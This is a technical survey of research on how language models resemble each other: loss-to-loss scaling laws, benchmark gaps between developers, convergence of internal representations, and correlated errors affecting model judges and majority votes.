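In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) did this using more than 6,000 checkpoints. They trained models of two designs, Llama (a transformer) and Mamba, on three corpora: FineWeb-Edu, C4 and a version of the Pile without copyrighted material. They also included other groups' published models. They measured each checkpoint's loss on ordinary text and on the correct answers to nine multiple-choice tests.

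The two losses followed a shifted power law, a formula that Brandfonbrener and colleagues had already proposed for one model design:

L_y ≈ K(L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

L_x is the loss on one dataset, such as web pages, and L_y is the loss on another, such as a test. E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that models trained on the corpus could reach on each dataset. K and κ are constants fitted to the checkpoints.

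A simple version of the formula follows from ordinary scaling laws. Suppose that training at scale s leaves an excess loss of a·s^−p on the first dataset and b·s^−q on the second. Solving the first expression for s and putting the result into the second gives

L_y − E_y = b((L_x − E_x)/a)^(q/p)

This is the shifted power law with κ = q/p. For example, if κ is 0.5, cutting the excess loss on web pages to a quarter of its value halves the excess loss on the test.

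Training a model for longer moves it along its curve. Mayilvahanan and colleagues changed one part of the training at a time, trained again from scratch, and checked whether the new checkpoints fell on the same curve. They measured the area between the old and new curves, with losses in bits per byte of text so that models with different tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) were comparable:

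| What changed | Area between the curves |
| --- | --- |
| Corpus | 0.22 |
| Design (Llama or Mamba) | 0.02 |
| Model size | 0.02 |
| Length of text the model sees at once | 0.02 |
| Optimiser settings | 0.02 |
| Tokenizer | 0.01 |

Changing the corpus moved the curve about ten times as far as any other change. Even removing duplicates from the Pile shifted it slightly. A model's size strongly affects how far along the curve it gets, but hardly affects which curve it is on.

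The same pattern appears in individual models. These had about 420 million parameters and had trained on roughly 8 billion tokens. MMLU covers school and professional subjects, and PIQA covers everyday physical common sense. The figures are losses:

| Corpus | Design | MMLU | PIQA | Average of five tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.24 | 3.96 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.14 | 3.94 | 3.88 |
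| The Pile | Llama | 4.46 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 4.51 | 4.14 | 4.70 |
| C4 | Llama | 5.33 | 3.76 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 5.04 | 3.73 | 4.75 |

Models trained on FineWeb-Edu's educational pages did much better on MMLU than models trained on C4, which did slightly better on PIQA. This pattern is hard to explain by a single underlying ability alone, since a change in that ability would have moved both scores in the same direction. The results better fit a mixed explanation, in which more training improves prediction in general and so raises scores together, while the corpus determines how much each test benefits.

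The result means that rival developers could get similar scores from quite different designs if their corpora are similar, but it doesn't show that this has happened with commercial models. The models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained had at most 420 million parameters. The already published models they studied had up to 20 billion, but the largest had all been trained on the Pile. The corpora are also older and far smaller than those developers use now, and the study didn't cover post-training, which could change how a base model's loss relates to a chatbot's scores.

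The comparison of training methods also has gaps. The optimiser result covers only different settings of AdamW, because most runs with the other optimiser, Adam, failed. Some published models deviated from the expected curve, possibly because they used the same parameters for reading tokens and predicting them. In other work the team cites, gradually adding layers during training changed how loss relates to accuracy. The study measured the loss on correct answers, which can fall without raising a score. One Mamba model followed the formula on a hard science test even though it never did better than guessing.

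### How close rival developers are

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many tests into one number, on a scale that Epoch AI sets so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from its release in March 2023. According to Epoch AI, 17 models then held the lead up to June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks.

Those figures count models, and often one OpenAI model overtook another. In a table that Epoch AI published in September 2026, the lead had passed between companies nine times by June, always among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some of these changes are within the margin of error. Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 by only 0.3 points. The September table also ranks Claude Fable 5 above GPT-5.5 Pro, but an earlier edition ranked them in the opposite order.

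The same table gives these scores for each developer's best model as of early August 2026:

| Developer | Model | ECI | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 154.7 to 159.7 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 154.6 to 158.3 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 152.5 to 157.1 |
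| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 154.4 | 152.2 to 156.1 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 154.3 | 152.1 to 156.6 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 153.9 | 152.4 to 155.9 |

The top score had been rising by 14 points a year, so the 8.6-point gap between first and last equals about seven months of progress. The scores in the middle of the table are too close to rank with confidence.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are also fairly close behind. Epoch AI found that the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, between January and May 2026. An open model counted as caught up once the closed model was no longer significantly better. If the open model must have the higher score, the lag is six months. Epoch AI's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

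The true lag may be longer, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers focus more on the public ones. Closed developers also don't always release their best models. Some open models have trained on the outputs of stronger ones, so a short lag isn't good evidence that their developers could have reached the same level independently.

### Similar levels, different profiles

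Two models can have the same overall level and still be good at different things. If one scores 80 in mathematics and 60 in programming, and the other scores 60 and 80, their averages are the same. An index hides this difference. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may have a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field.

The open-weight lag varies by skill, which shows that profiles still differ. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, put the lag at 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and at about 7 months for reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly in September. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old Claude model on narrow cyber tasks, but only a seven-month-old one on longer exercises. These lags come from different models, dates and methods,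 so the exact differences aren't reliable. AISI's comparison is better evidence of an uneven profile because it used the same open model for both kinds of task.

The general factor is least useful for comparing closely matched models. It explains much of the difference in scores when the data include both GPT-4 and its successors from several years later, because their overall levels are far apart. Among models at almost the same level, it can explain hardly any of the differences on particular tests. Epoch AI notes that when a test has been run only on recent models, its rankings may differ more from those of other tests. The 2026 leaders can therefore be close on the index even if one is clearly better at programming and another at mathematics.

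## Whether models' internal representations converge (from 2024)

Each layer of a model produces its own representation of the input. Researchers compare two models' representations by looking at how they arrange the same set of inputs, for example by checking whether inputs that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. The representations can't be compared number by number, because they may use different coordinates and even have different lengths.

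### Measuring similarity

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap counts shared neighbours. For each of n inputs, one finds the k other inputs with the closest representations in model A, and does the same in model B. The score is the share of neighbours that the two models have in common, averaged over all inputs:

overlap = (1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

N_A(i) is the set of input i's k nearest neighbours in model A. Suppose that two models represent each of five words by a single number, and that k is 1:

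| Word | Model A | Nearest in A | Model B | Nearest in B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cat | 1 | dog | 60 | dog |
| dog | 2 | cat | 50 | horse |
| horse | 4 | dog | 47 | dog |
| car | 8 | bus | 20 | bus |
| bus | 9 | car | 10 | car |

The models agree on four of the five neighbours, so the overlap is 0.8. Model B uses larger numbers and puts the words in the opposite order, but neither difference affects the overlap. If the models were unrelated, B's neighbours for a word would be a random choice of k from the other n − 1 words. Each of A's neighbours would then have a k/(n − 1) chance of being among them, so the expected overlap would also be k/(n − 1), or 0.25 here.

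Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also takes account of how similar the inputs are. One first subtracts the model's average representation from each input's, then makes a table of the dot products between every pair of inputs. If K and L are the tables for the two models,

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

CKA equals 1 when one table is a multiple of the other, and for the five words it is 0.97. Rotating a model's representations, or multiplying them all by the same number, changes neither score. But if a model stretches long distances more than short ones, CKA can fall even though every input keeps the same neighbours.

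### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi joined the early layers of one image-recognition network to the later layers of another through a simple learned conversion, and the combined network still worked well. Later studies found that larger networks resembled each other more. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their training tasks, data and types of input differ. The name compares images and text to the shadows in Plato's allegory of the cave, which are all that the prisoners see of real objects.

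Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models that differed in design, training task and dataset. Models that did well on more tasks in a standard vision benchmark had similar representations, while weaker models' representations varied more.

Huh and colleagues then compared vision models with language models, using captioned images from Wikipedia. A vision model represented each image, a language model represented its caption, and they measured how often the two models gave a pair the same neighbours. Agreement was higher for language models with lower loss and for better vision models. However, the highest overlap was only 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether this reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or major differences.

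The vision models that agreed most with the language models were the CLIP models, which had learned from images with captions. Other vision models had never trained on text, so a shared text corpus can't explain why they also agreed with the language models. This is the best evidence that the agreement comes partly from a shared world, although human choices could also be a common cause, because people decide both what to photograph and what to write about.

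The team suggested three pressures towards convergence. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so models that do more tasks have fewer options, and next-token prediction amounts to many tasks at once. Second, a larger model is more likely to be able to come close to the best representation, if there is one. Third, a bias towards simple solutions could stop a large model from settling on a needlessly complicated one that works equally well.

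They also gave a mathematical argument, which begins with an idealised world made up of separate events. Suppose that "the dog barks" and "the postman arrives" happen close together eight times as often as chance predicts. If a camera always turns each event into its own distinct picture, and a writer always turns it into its own distinct sentence, the two pictures will also occur together eight times as often as chance, and so will the two sentences. Their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is therefore 3 bits in both cases. Now suppose that one model learns to tell pictures that occur close together from random pairs, and another does the same for sentences. As with word2vec, the ideal solution is

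f(a) · f(b) = PMI(a, b) + constant

where f(a) is the representation of a. Both models end up with the same table of dot products, apart from the constant, even if their coordinates are completely different. In a test on real data, the co-occurrence of colours in photographs and of colour words in text both gave roughly the arrangement of colours that people perceive.

The proof assumes that pictures and sentences contain the same information, but real ones don't. Huh and colleagues point out that a photograph can't easily express a belief in freedom of speech, and that words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse. They found that more detailed captions increased the agreement between language and vision models, as one would expect if missing information limits it. They also noted that robotics hasn't shown the same convergence, and that highly specialised systems might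 never converge. Researchers' habits may also cause convergence, because many developers try to imitate human reasoning and choose designs that suit the available hardware. This could make models alike whether or not they had learned the best description of the world.

### Translating between embedding spaces

An embedding model turns a passage of text into one vector, so that a search engine can find passages with similar meanings. Vectors from different embedding models normally can't be compared. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a program called vec2vec to translate between two models' vectors without any examples of the same passage embedded by both models.

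vec2vec converts vectors from either model into a shared space, and from there into either model's own space. Its training has four main aims:

1. A vector that goes into the shared space and back to its own model should return almost unchanged.
2. A vector translated to the other model and back should also return almost unchanged.
3. Translation should preserve the dot products between vectors.
4. A second network should be unable to tell translated vectors from real ones, or which model a vector in the shared space came from.

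None of these requires knowing which vectors belong together. The method can work only if the two models arrange passages in similar ways, just as two unlabelled maps can be lined up only if they show the same coastline.

The team trained each translator on a million passages per model, with no passages in common. They then tested whether the translation of a new passage's vector was closer to the correct vector than to any of 8,191 others. For embedding models built on different base networks, the translation was closest to the correct vector 82% to 100% of the time. When both models were built on the same base network, BERT, the original vectors matched at least 99% of the time without translation. These models had probably kept coordinates inherited from BERT, so their similarity is better evidence of their common origin than of convergence from learning about the same world.

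The translators worked less well on unfamiliar material. Those trained on Wikipedia questions and answers matched only 1% to 60% of hospital records when translating between models with different base networks. Translation to and from CLIP, which was trained partly on images, succeeded 0% to 72% of the time. Training the translators was also unstable, so the team used the best of several attempts.

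Jha and colleagues consider this compelling evidence for a stronger form of the Platonic hypothesis for text. Their results show that text models can share enough structure to identify individual passages. But all the models in the main test learned from text, probably including many of the same web pages, so the results can't show whether that structure comes from the world the text describes or from overlapping training data. The similarity also creates a practical risk, because someone who steals a database of vectors could translate them into a familiar model's space. For some pairs of models, the team recovered information from as many as 80% of a sample of emails this way.

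### Correcting for chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can appear more alike even when their representations are unrelated. For CKA, the score expected by chance rises with the width of the representations, meaning how many numbers each contains. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact formula for the average over random pairings:

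expected CKA = √(D_A × D_B) / (n − 1)

D_A and D_B are the models' effective dimensions, roughly the number of independent directions in which their representations vary. With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated models would score about 0.05 if both had an effective dimension of 50, and 0.39 if both had an effective dimension of 400. If the measure is instead the overlap between ten nearest neighbours, the expected score for unrelated models is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, regardless of the models' width.

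Another problem is that researchers don't know in advance which layers correspond, so they often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. For models with 24 and 32 layers, that is the highest of 768 scores. The more scores there are, the higher the best one is likely to be by chance.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by shuffling the inputs of one model, so that each image was compared with a random caption. They repeated the whole calculation many times, including the search for the best layers, to find out what scores chance could produce. If t is a threshold that chance exceeds at most 5% of the time, the corrected score is

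(score − t) / (1 − t)

or zero if the original score is below t. For example, a score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20.

They applied the correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but found little evidence that the overall arrangement converges. They called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student. If they are right, much of the apparent global convergence came from the models' sizes and the method of comparison, so neither shared data nor a shared world is needed to explain that part.

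In October 2026, Shi and colleagues replied that the correction may have removed the global trend. The threshold depends mainly on the layers with the highest chance scores, which may not be the layers that match best. For example, if a small model has a best score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.10, and a larger one has a best score of 0.45 and a threshold of 0.25, their corrected scores are 0.33 and 0.27, so the small model appears to match better.

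They measured this effect in four families of language models. The table gives the average rank correlation between a language model's size and its CKA with vision models:

| Family | Before correction | After correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained in Pythia, where the original scores rose faster than the threshold. When the team compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best ones, the CKA trend kept its direction after correction in all four families. The correction also had little effect on a version of CKA whose expected score is zero at every layer.

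Whether global convergence is real is still an open question. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA results cover only three model sizes each. Correcting each pair of layers before choosing the best pair reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, although the team had predicted it wouldn't. Normalising the representations differently reversed the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layers, for both CKA and neighbour overlap, so the trend in neighbour overlap may be less reliable than it seemed.

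### Agreement on neighbours but not distances

Unlike CKA, neighbour overlap considers only nearby inputs and ignores their exact distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these two differences by using a global measure that ignores exact distances. The measure is based on the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of n − 1 links that connects all n inputs with the smallest total length, and it gives the share of these links that two models have in common. After the shuffling correction, this share was above chance for all 204 pairs of models and generally rose with model size, as neighbour overlap did.

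They then gave less weight to shared links whose lengths differed between the two models, after putting the lengths on a common scale:

weight = exp(−|ln(d_A/d_B)| / τ)

Here d_A and d_B are the two lengths, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. If the lengths differ by 10%, the link counts as 0.91 when τ is 1, 0.39 when τ is 0.1, and almost nothing when τ is 0.01. At these settings, neighbour overlap kept 86%, 39% and 5.8% of its original value, and tree overlap kept 83%, 35% and 5.5%. The stricter test necessarily lowered scores, but it also flattened their rise with model size. You et al. concluded that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

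Shi and colleagues doubt that the tree is good evidence of global agreement. The tree always includes the link between an input and its nearest neighbour, because if that link were missing, it could replace a longer one and reduce the total length. These nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links shared by the vision and language models. The other links matched more often than chance in nearly all model pairs, but this agreement did not clearly increase with model size.

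Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) suggest in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* why models might agree on neighbours but not distances. They propose that a representation is roughly a weighted sum of a few attributes, such as "animal" or "striped", and that good models agree on which attributes an input has but weight them differently. Inputs that share many attributes would then be close in any good model, but exactly how close would vary. As evidence, they extracted such attributes from a range of models and found that the attributes typically matched better across models than the full representations did.

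Measured agreement also depends on the number of inputs tested. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke and colleagues, 2026), as Shi and colleagues describe it, found that overlap between vision and language models fell sharply on larger sets unless the number of neighbours compared grew in proportion. With more inputs, each input's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it, so two models have to agree on finer distinctions to pick the same ones. In Shi and colleagues' own test, the median overlap fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. The overlap expected by chance fell even faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the median overlap rose from about 2 times chance to about 14 times.

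For pairs of Pythia models that differed only in random seed, overlap hardly changed as the set grew. This suggests that models with the same data and design can agree on fine details, while agreement between vision and language models is much coarser. If a shared world causes this coarser agreement, it seems to fix the broad groupings but leave many details open.

### Shared data and shared design

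Changing the training data is a more direct way to find out what makes models' representations similar than comparing finished models. In *Causes and consequences of representational similarity in machine learning models* (2025), Zeyu Li and colleagues varied how much models' datasets and tasks overlapped. Usama and Chang's *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) cites the study as evidence that both kinds of overlap make representations more similar.

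The amount of data may also matter. Bangachev and colleagues found that, among common English words, language models and embedding models agreed more about the neighbours of frequent words than of rarer ones. They attribute this to noise, because a model has less evidence about where to place a rare word. Fehlauer and colleagues found a similar pattern in the predictions of the Pythia runs, which agreed best on frequent tokens. If noise is the reason, more text should bring models closer together even when they train on different documents, as long as the words have similar uses in both corpora.

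Similar designs can also give models similar representations before training. Usama and Chang compared 14 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness, then repeated the comparison with random parameters. The average CKA was 0.864 for the untrained models and 0.612 for the trained ones. Overlap of the five nearest neighbours was also higher for the untrained models, at 0.592 compared with 0.435, where less than 0.01 would be expected by chance.

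The untrained models' representations probably agreed because all the models received the same problems and had similar designs, so similar texts produced similar representations even with random parameters. Shuffling doesn't correct for this, because the agreement comes from the texts. Comparisons between language models therefore need an untrained baseline too. This explanation is much less plausible for agreement between vision and language models, because the pixels of an image don't resemble the words of its caption.

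Usama and Chang attribute the similarity that remains after training to shared design and shared data statistics, not to convergence on a common model of reality. The lower scores suggest that training made these models less alike overall. But they don't show how much of the remaining similarity comes from the design, because training could have replaced one kind of similarity with another.

The trained models were also much more alike in earlier layers than in later ones. Usama and Chang divided each model at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Pairs of models had a higher CKA on problems they answered differently (0.951) than on problems they answered the same way (0.906). Similar representations of a question are therefore a poor guide to whether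 two models will give the same answer.

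## How often models give the same wrong answer (from 2025)

Models can represent a question similarly and still answer it differently, so researchers also compare their answers. Counting how often two models agree is misleading, because accurate models agree often just by being right. If two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right on 81% of questions (0.9 × 0.9) and both wrong on 1%, so their results will match on 82%.

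### Correcting for accuracy

In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues proposed a correction called error consistency, which they used to compare image classifiers with people:

error consistency = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

The overlap is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong. Two models with 90% accuracy would overlap on 82% of questions by chance. If they overlap on 94%, their error consistency is (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. A value of 0 means no more overlap than chance would produce, and 1 means complete overlap. In this example, both models are wrong on 7% of questions, seven times as many as chance would produce.

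In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) pointed out two weaknesses in this measure. It counts any two wrong answers as agreement, even if one model says Paris is in Spain and the other says Italy. It also ignores confidence, so two models that split their probability 51–49 and 49–51 between two options count as disagreeing completely.

Their own measure, CAPA, keeps the formula but changes what counts as agreement. It uses the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each drew one at random from its own probabilities:

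observed agreement = average over all questions of Σ p₁(option) × p₂(option)

The expected agreement is that of two unrelated models with the same accuracy that spread their wrong answers evenly over the options. For two 90% models and four options, it is 0.81 + 0.01/3, or 0.813. Here is how the two measures score the pair above, assuming that both models are always certain:

| Same wrong answer on | Error consistency | CAPA |
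| --- | --- | --- |
| All of the 7% that both get wrong | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Four-sevenths of them | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| None of them | 0.67 | 0.30 |

Because the similarity score uses probabilities, two identical models get less than 1 if they are unsure of their answers. Models could therefore seem to grow more alike just by growing more confident.

### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

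Goel and colleagues sorted 130 open models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in its group. They used MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. CAPA rose with accuracy on both, and in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro. It also rose when they counted only each model's top answer, so growing confidence can't fully explain the trend. However, a measure that compares the full probabilities without correcting for accuracy showed no clear trend.

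Comparing only models from different developers doesn't fully remove shared ancestry. For example, the list includes Nvidia's Mistral-NeMo-Minitron, which builds on a Mistral model.

The team also made a preliminary search for causes. Harder questions weren't the reason, since similarity was about the same at every level of difficulty, apart from a slight rise on the hardest. The trend was steeper among models fine-tuned to follow instructions than among base models, perhaps because developers use similar fine-tuning data. To test the effect of design, they compared a Mamba model from the Falcon family with a Falcon transformer, and both with Llama and Mistral transformers of similar accuracy. The figures are CAPA scores:

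| Pair | Base models | Fine-tuned models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.02 | 0.16 |

Goel and colleagues concluded that a different design may not be enough to make models diverse. But in every comparison, the Mamba model was less similar to Llama and Mistral than the Falcon transformer was, so design may have some effect. The base models were barely more alike than chance would predict, which suggests that much of the similarity came from fine-tuning. However, part of the increase after fine-tuning could be due to the models' higher confidence in their answers, if fine-tuning had that effect.

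### Error agreement on two leaderboards

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured error agreement (how often two models that are both wrong give the same answer) for every pair of models on two public leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Average error agreement | Random choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
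| HELM, from Stanford | 71 | 14,042 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Models choosing at random would agree less often on the Hugging Face questions, because most of them have ten options. Correcting for chance in the same way as above gives 0.34 for Hugging Face and 0.40 for HELM, which are closer together than the uncorrected figures. All the Hugging Face pairs and 97.5% of the HELM pairs agreed more often than they would have by choosing at random.

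On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. Separately trained models are very unlikely to match this closely, so an undisclosed connection or a mistake in the records seems more plausible.

They then used regression to estimate how much each shared feature adds to error agreement. Adding up their coefficients gives these predictions, where "more accurate" means one standard deviation above the average model:

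| Pair of models | Hugging Face | HELM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average accuracy, different companies | 40% | 60% |
| Average accuracy, same company | 46% | 62% |
| Average accuracy, same company and base design | 54% | n/a |
| Both less accurate, different companies | 39% | 52% |
| Both more accurate, different companies | 45% | 74% |

Accuracy mattered far more than whether models came from the same company on HELM, while a shared company and design mattered more on Hugging Face. Results from both leaderboards support the claim that better models make more similar mistakes, but the effect is small on Hugging Face, the larger of the two. The recorded features left 66% of the variation unexplained on Hugging Face and 39% on HELM.

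### Wrong answers that attract everyone

These chance figures assume a model that doesn't know the answer is equally likely to choose any wrong option. Exam writers try to prevent that by basing wrong options on plausible mistakes. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to the right one, and that more accurate models may prefer them.

*FinExam-10K* (2026) found that models' wrong answers to finance exam questions clustered strongly. On the median question, 92% of them fell on one option. Random choice would have put about 61% there, because a handful of random answers always bunches somewhat. The paper warns that the way examiners write wrong options may cause the clustering. People's wrong answers also clustered in *DialToM* (2026), a test of understanding conversations. Nearly all the wrong answers that lay participants gave to a question fell on the same option,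 which the designers had made to resemble the right one. By contrast, *Mind's Eye* (2026) found that models' wrong answers to visual puzzles were spread roughly evenly.

If the answer options alone caused the agreement, models and people should choose the same wrong answers. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) tested this on 502 reading questions. The models' most common wrong answer was also the most common one among people on 54% of the questions, compared with 35% for random choice. So models and people share some of their common wrong answers, but far from all.

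Attractive wrong options could also partly explain why stronger models share more wrong answers, because some of these options are plausible only to someone who knows enough about the subject. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes six questions from GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, on which weaker models seemed to answer almost at random while stronger ones chose the same plausible wrong option.

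Mistakes in the answer key have a similar effect. *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors* (2026), which is about students' answers, notes that wrong answers also cluster when the key is wrong or a second option is defensible. These problems raise error agreement more for better models. For example, imagine a four-option test where 3% of the questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, and two models whose real mistakes are unrelated. If each model knows 50% of the answers, their error agreement will be about 34%, almost what random choice predicts. If each knows 95%, it will be about 89%, because most of the questions marked wrong for both models will be ones that both answered correctly but the key has wrong. Key mistakes therefore matter more on tests where models get nearly everything right. They can't explain much of the trend on MMLU-Pro,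 where even Llama 3.1 70B scored only 51% on the questions that Goel and colleagues used with model judges.

### A baseline taken from other models

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, adjusted the baseline for attractive options. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, and had each model answer every question five times. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate h, the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match. If the two models are wrong at rates p₁ and p₂, their expected agreement is

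h × p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂)

The fraction is the chance that both models are wrong, given that at least one is. If each is independently wrong 40% of the time, the fraction is 0.16/0.64, or 0.25. With three equally attractive wrong options, h is 1/3 and the expected agreement is 0.08. If one option attracts most models and h is 0.6, the expected agreement rises to 0.15. A pair that gives the same wrong answer in 30% of these cases would then score 0.18 after correction, compared with 0.24 when h is 1/3.

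The average corrected score was still about 0.14, so allowing for attractive options didn't eliminate the agreement. But the fraction is calculated as if the two models fail on unrelated questions. Both models get hard questions wrong, which raises the score even if they share no particular blind spot. The baseline also makes the corrected score understate mistakes that every model shares. If all 38 models learned the same misconception from the web, it would raise h and look like an attractive option.

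Tieman and Markou also wanted to predict which pairs of models share wrong answers. They ran the models' answers to open-ended prompts through a compression program, which saves more space when two texts have patterns in common. On all ten benchmarks, pairs whose open-ended answers had less in common tended to share fewer wrong answers, after adjusting for ability and similarity of meaning. The relationship was weak, with an average rank correlation of −0.22.

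Models can agree even when no right answer exists. In *Shared Imagination* (2024), Zhou and colleagues had models invent multiple-choice questions about things that don't exist, and had other models answer them. The models chose the answer the inventor had marked correct much more often than chance. With no facts to rely on, they must have had similar ideas of what sounds right, or picked up on how another model writes a correct option. The multiple-choice format probably increased agreement, because it offers only a few answers. On Li's open-ended questions about obscure facts, models from different companies rarely invented the same answer.

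### Errors in forecasts

Forecasts avoid the problem of attractive options because a model gives a probability instead of choosing from a list. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model's error is its forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Spiro contrasts this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and describes the three models as a single oracle with some noise.

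Some of the outcomes were probably in the training data, so Spiro flagged the 27% of questions on which all three models were right and extremely confident. Without those questions, the average correlation was 0.78, about the same as before. This check can miss outcomes that were in the training data of only one or two of the models.

A bigger problem is that subtracting the same outcome from two forecasts makes their errors correlate even if the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose half the questions turn out yes, and two forecasters each toss their own coin to choose between 30% and 70%. The variance of the outcome is 0.25 and that of each forecast is 0.04, so the correlation between their errors is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86, which is higher than any of Spiro's figures. Comparing forecasts separately for questions that turned out yes and no would be a better test.

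Spiro's results contain clearer evidence of a shared bias. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

### Models that judge other models

Developers often use one model to mark another's answers. Without an answer key, the judge tends to accept answers that match its own, including wrong ones. Suppose a judge would get 80 of 100 questions right and the model it marks gets 60. Both are right on 58 and both wrong on 18, and they give the same wrong answer to 60% of those 18. The judge will then accept about 69 answers, overestimating the model's score by 9 points. Kim and colleagues found that judges on HELM overestimated models weaker than themselves, especially ones from the same company, and underestimated stronger ones.

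Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark 39 models' written answers to MMLU-Pro questions. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct, and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. On the multiple-choice version, which has an answer key, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were more like their own, even after the team accounted for accuracy, so choosing a judge from another company doesn't guarantee fair marks.

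Similarity between models also limits what one can learn from another. When Goel and colleagues trained larger models on smaller models' answers, the larger models improved more on tasks where they and the smaller models had made different mistakes.

### How much a vote is worth

A majority vote can correct individual models' mistakes only if the models make different ones. Three models with 90% accuracy and independent mistakes would reach 97.2% by majority vote, and nine would reach 99.9%. If the models are still 90% accurate but all fail the same 7% of questions, and their other mistakes are independent, three reach only 92.7% and nine reach 93.0%. Any two of these models have an error consistency of about 0.68, almost the same as the pair at the start of this section.

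A standard formula expresses the loss as a number of independent votes. If n models have an average error correlation of ρ,

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This is the number of independent models whose average error would vary as much as that of the n correlated models. As n grows, it approaches 1/ρ, so adding more models of the same kind soon stops helping.

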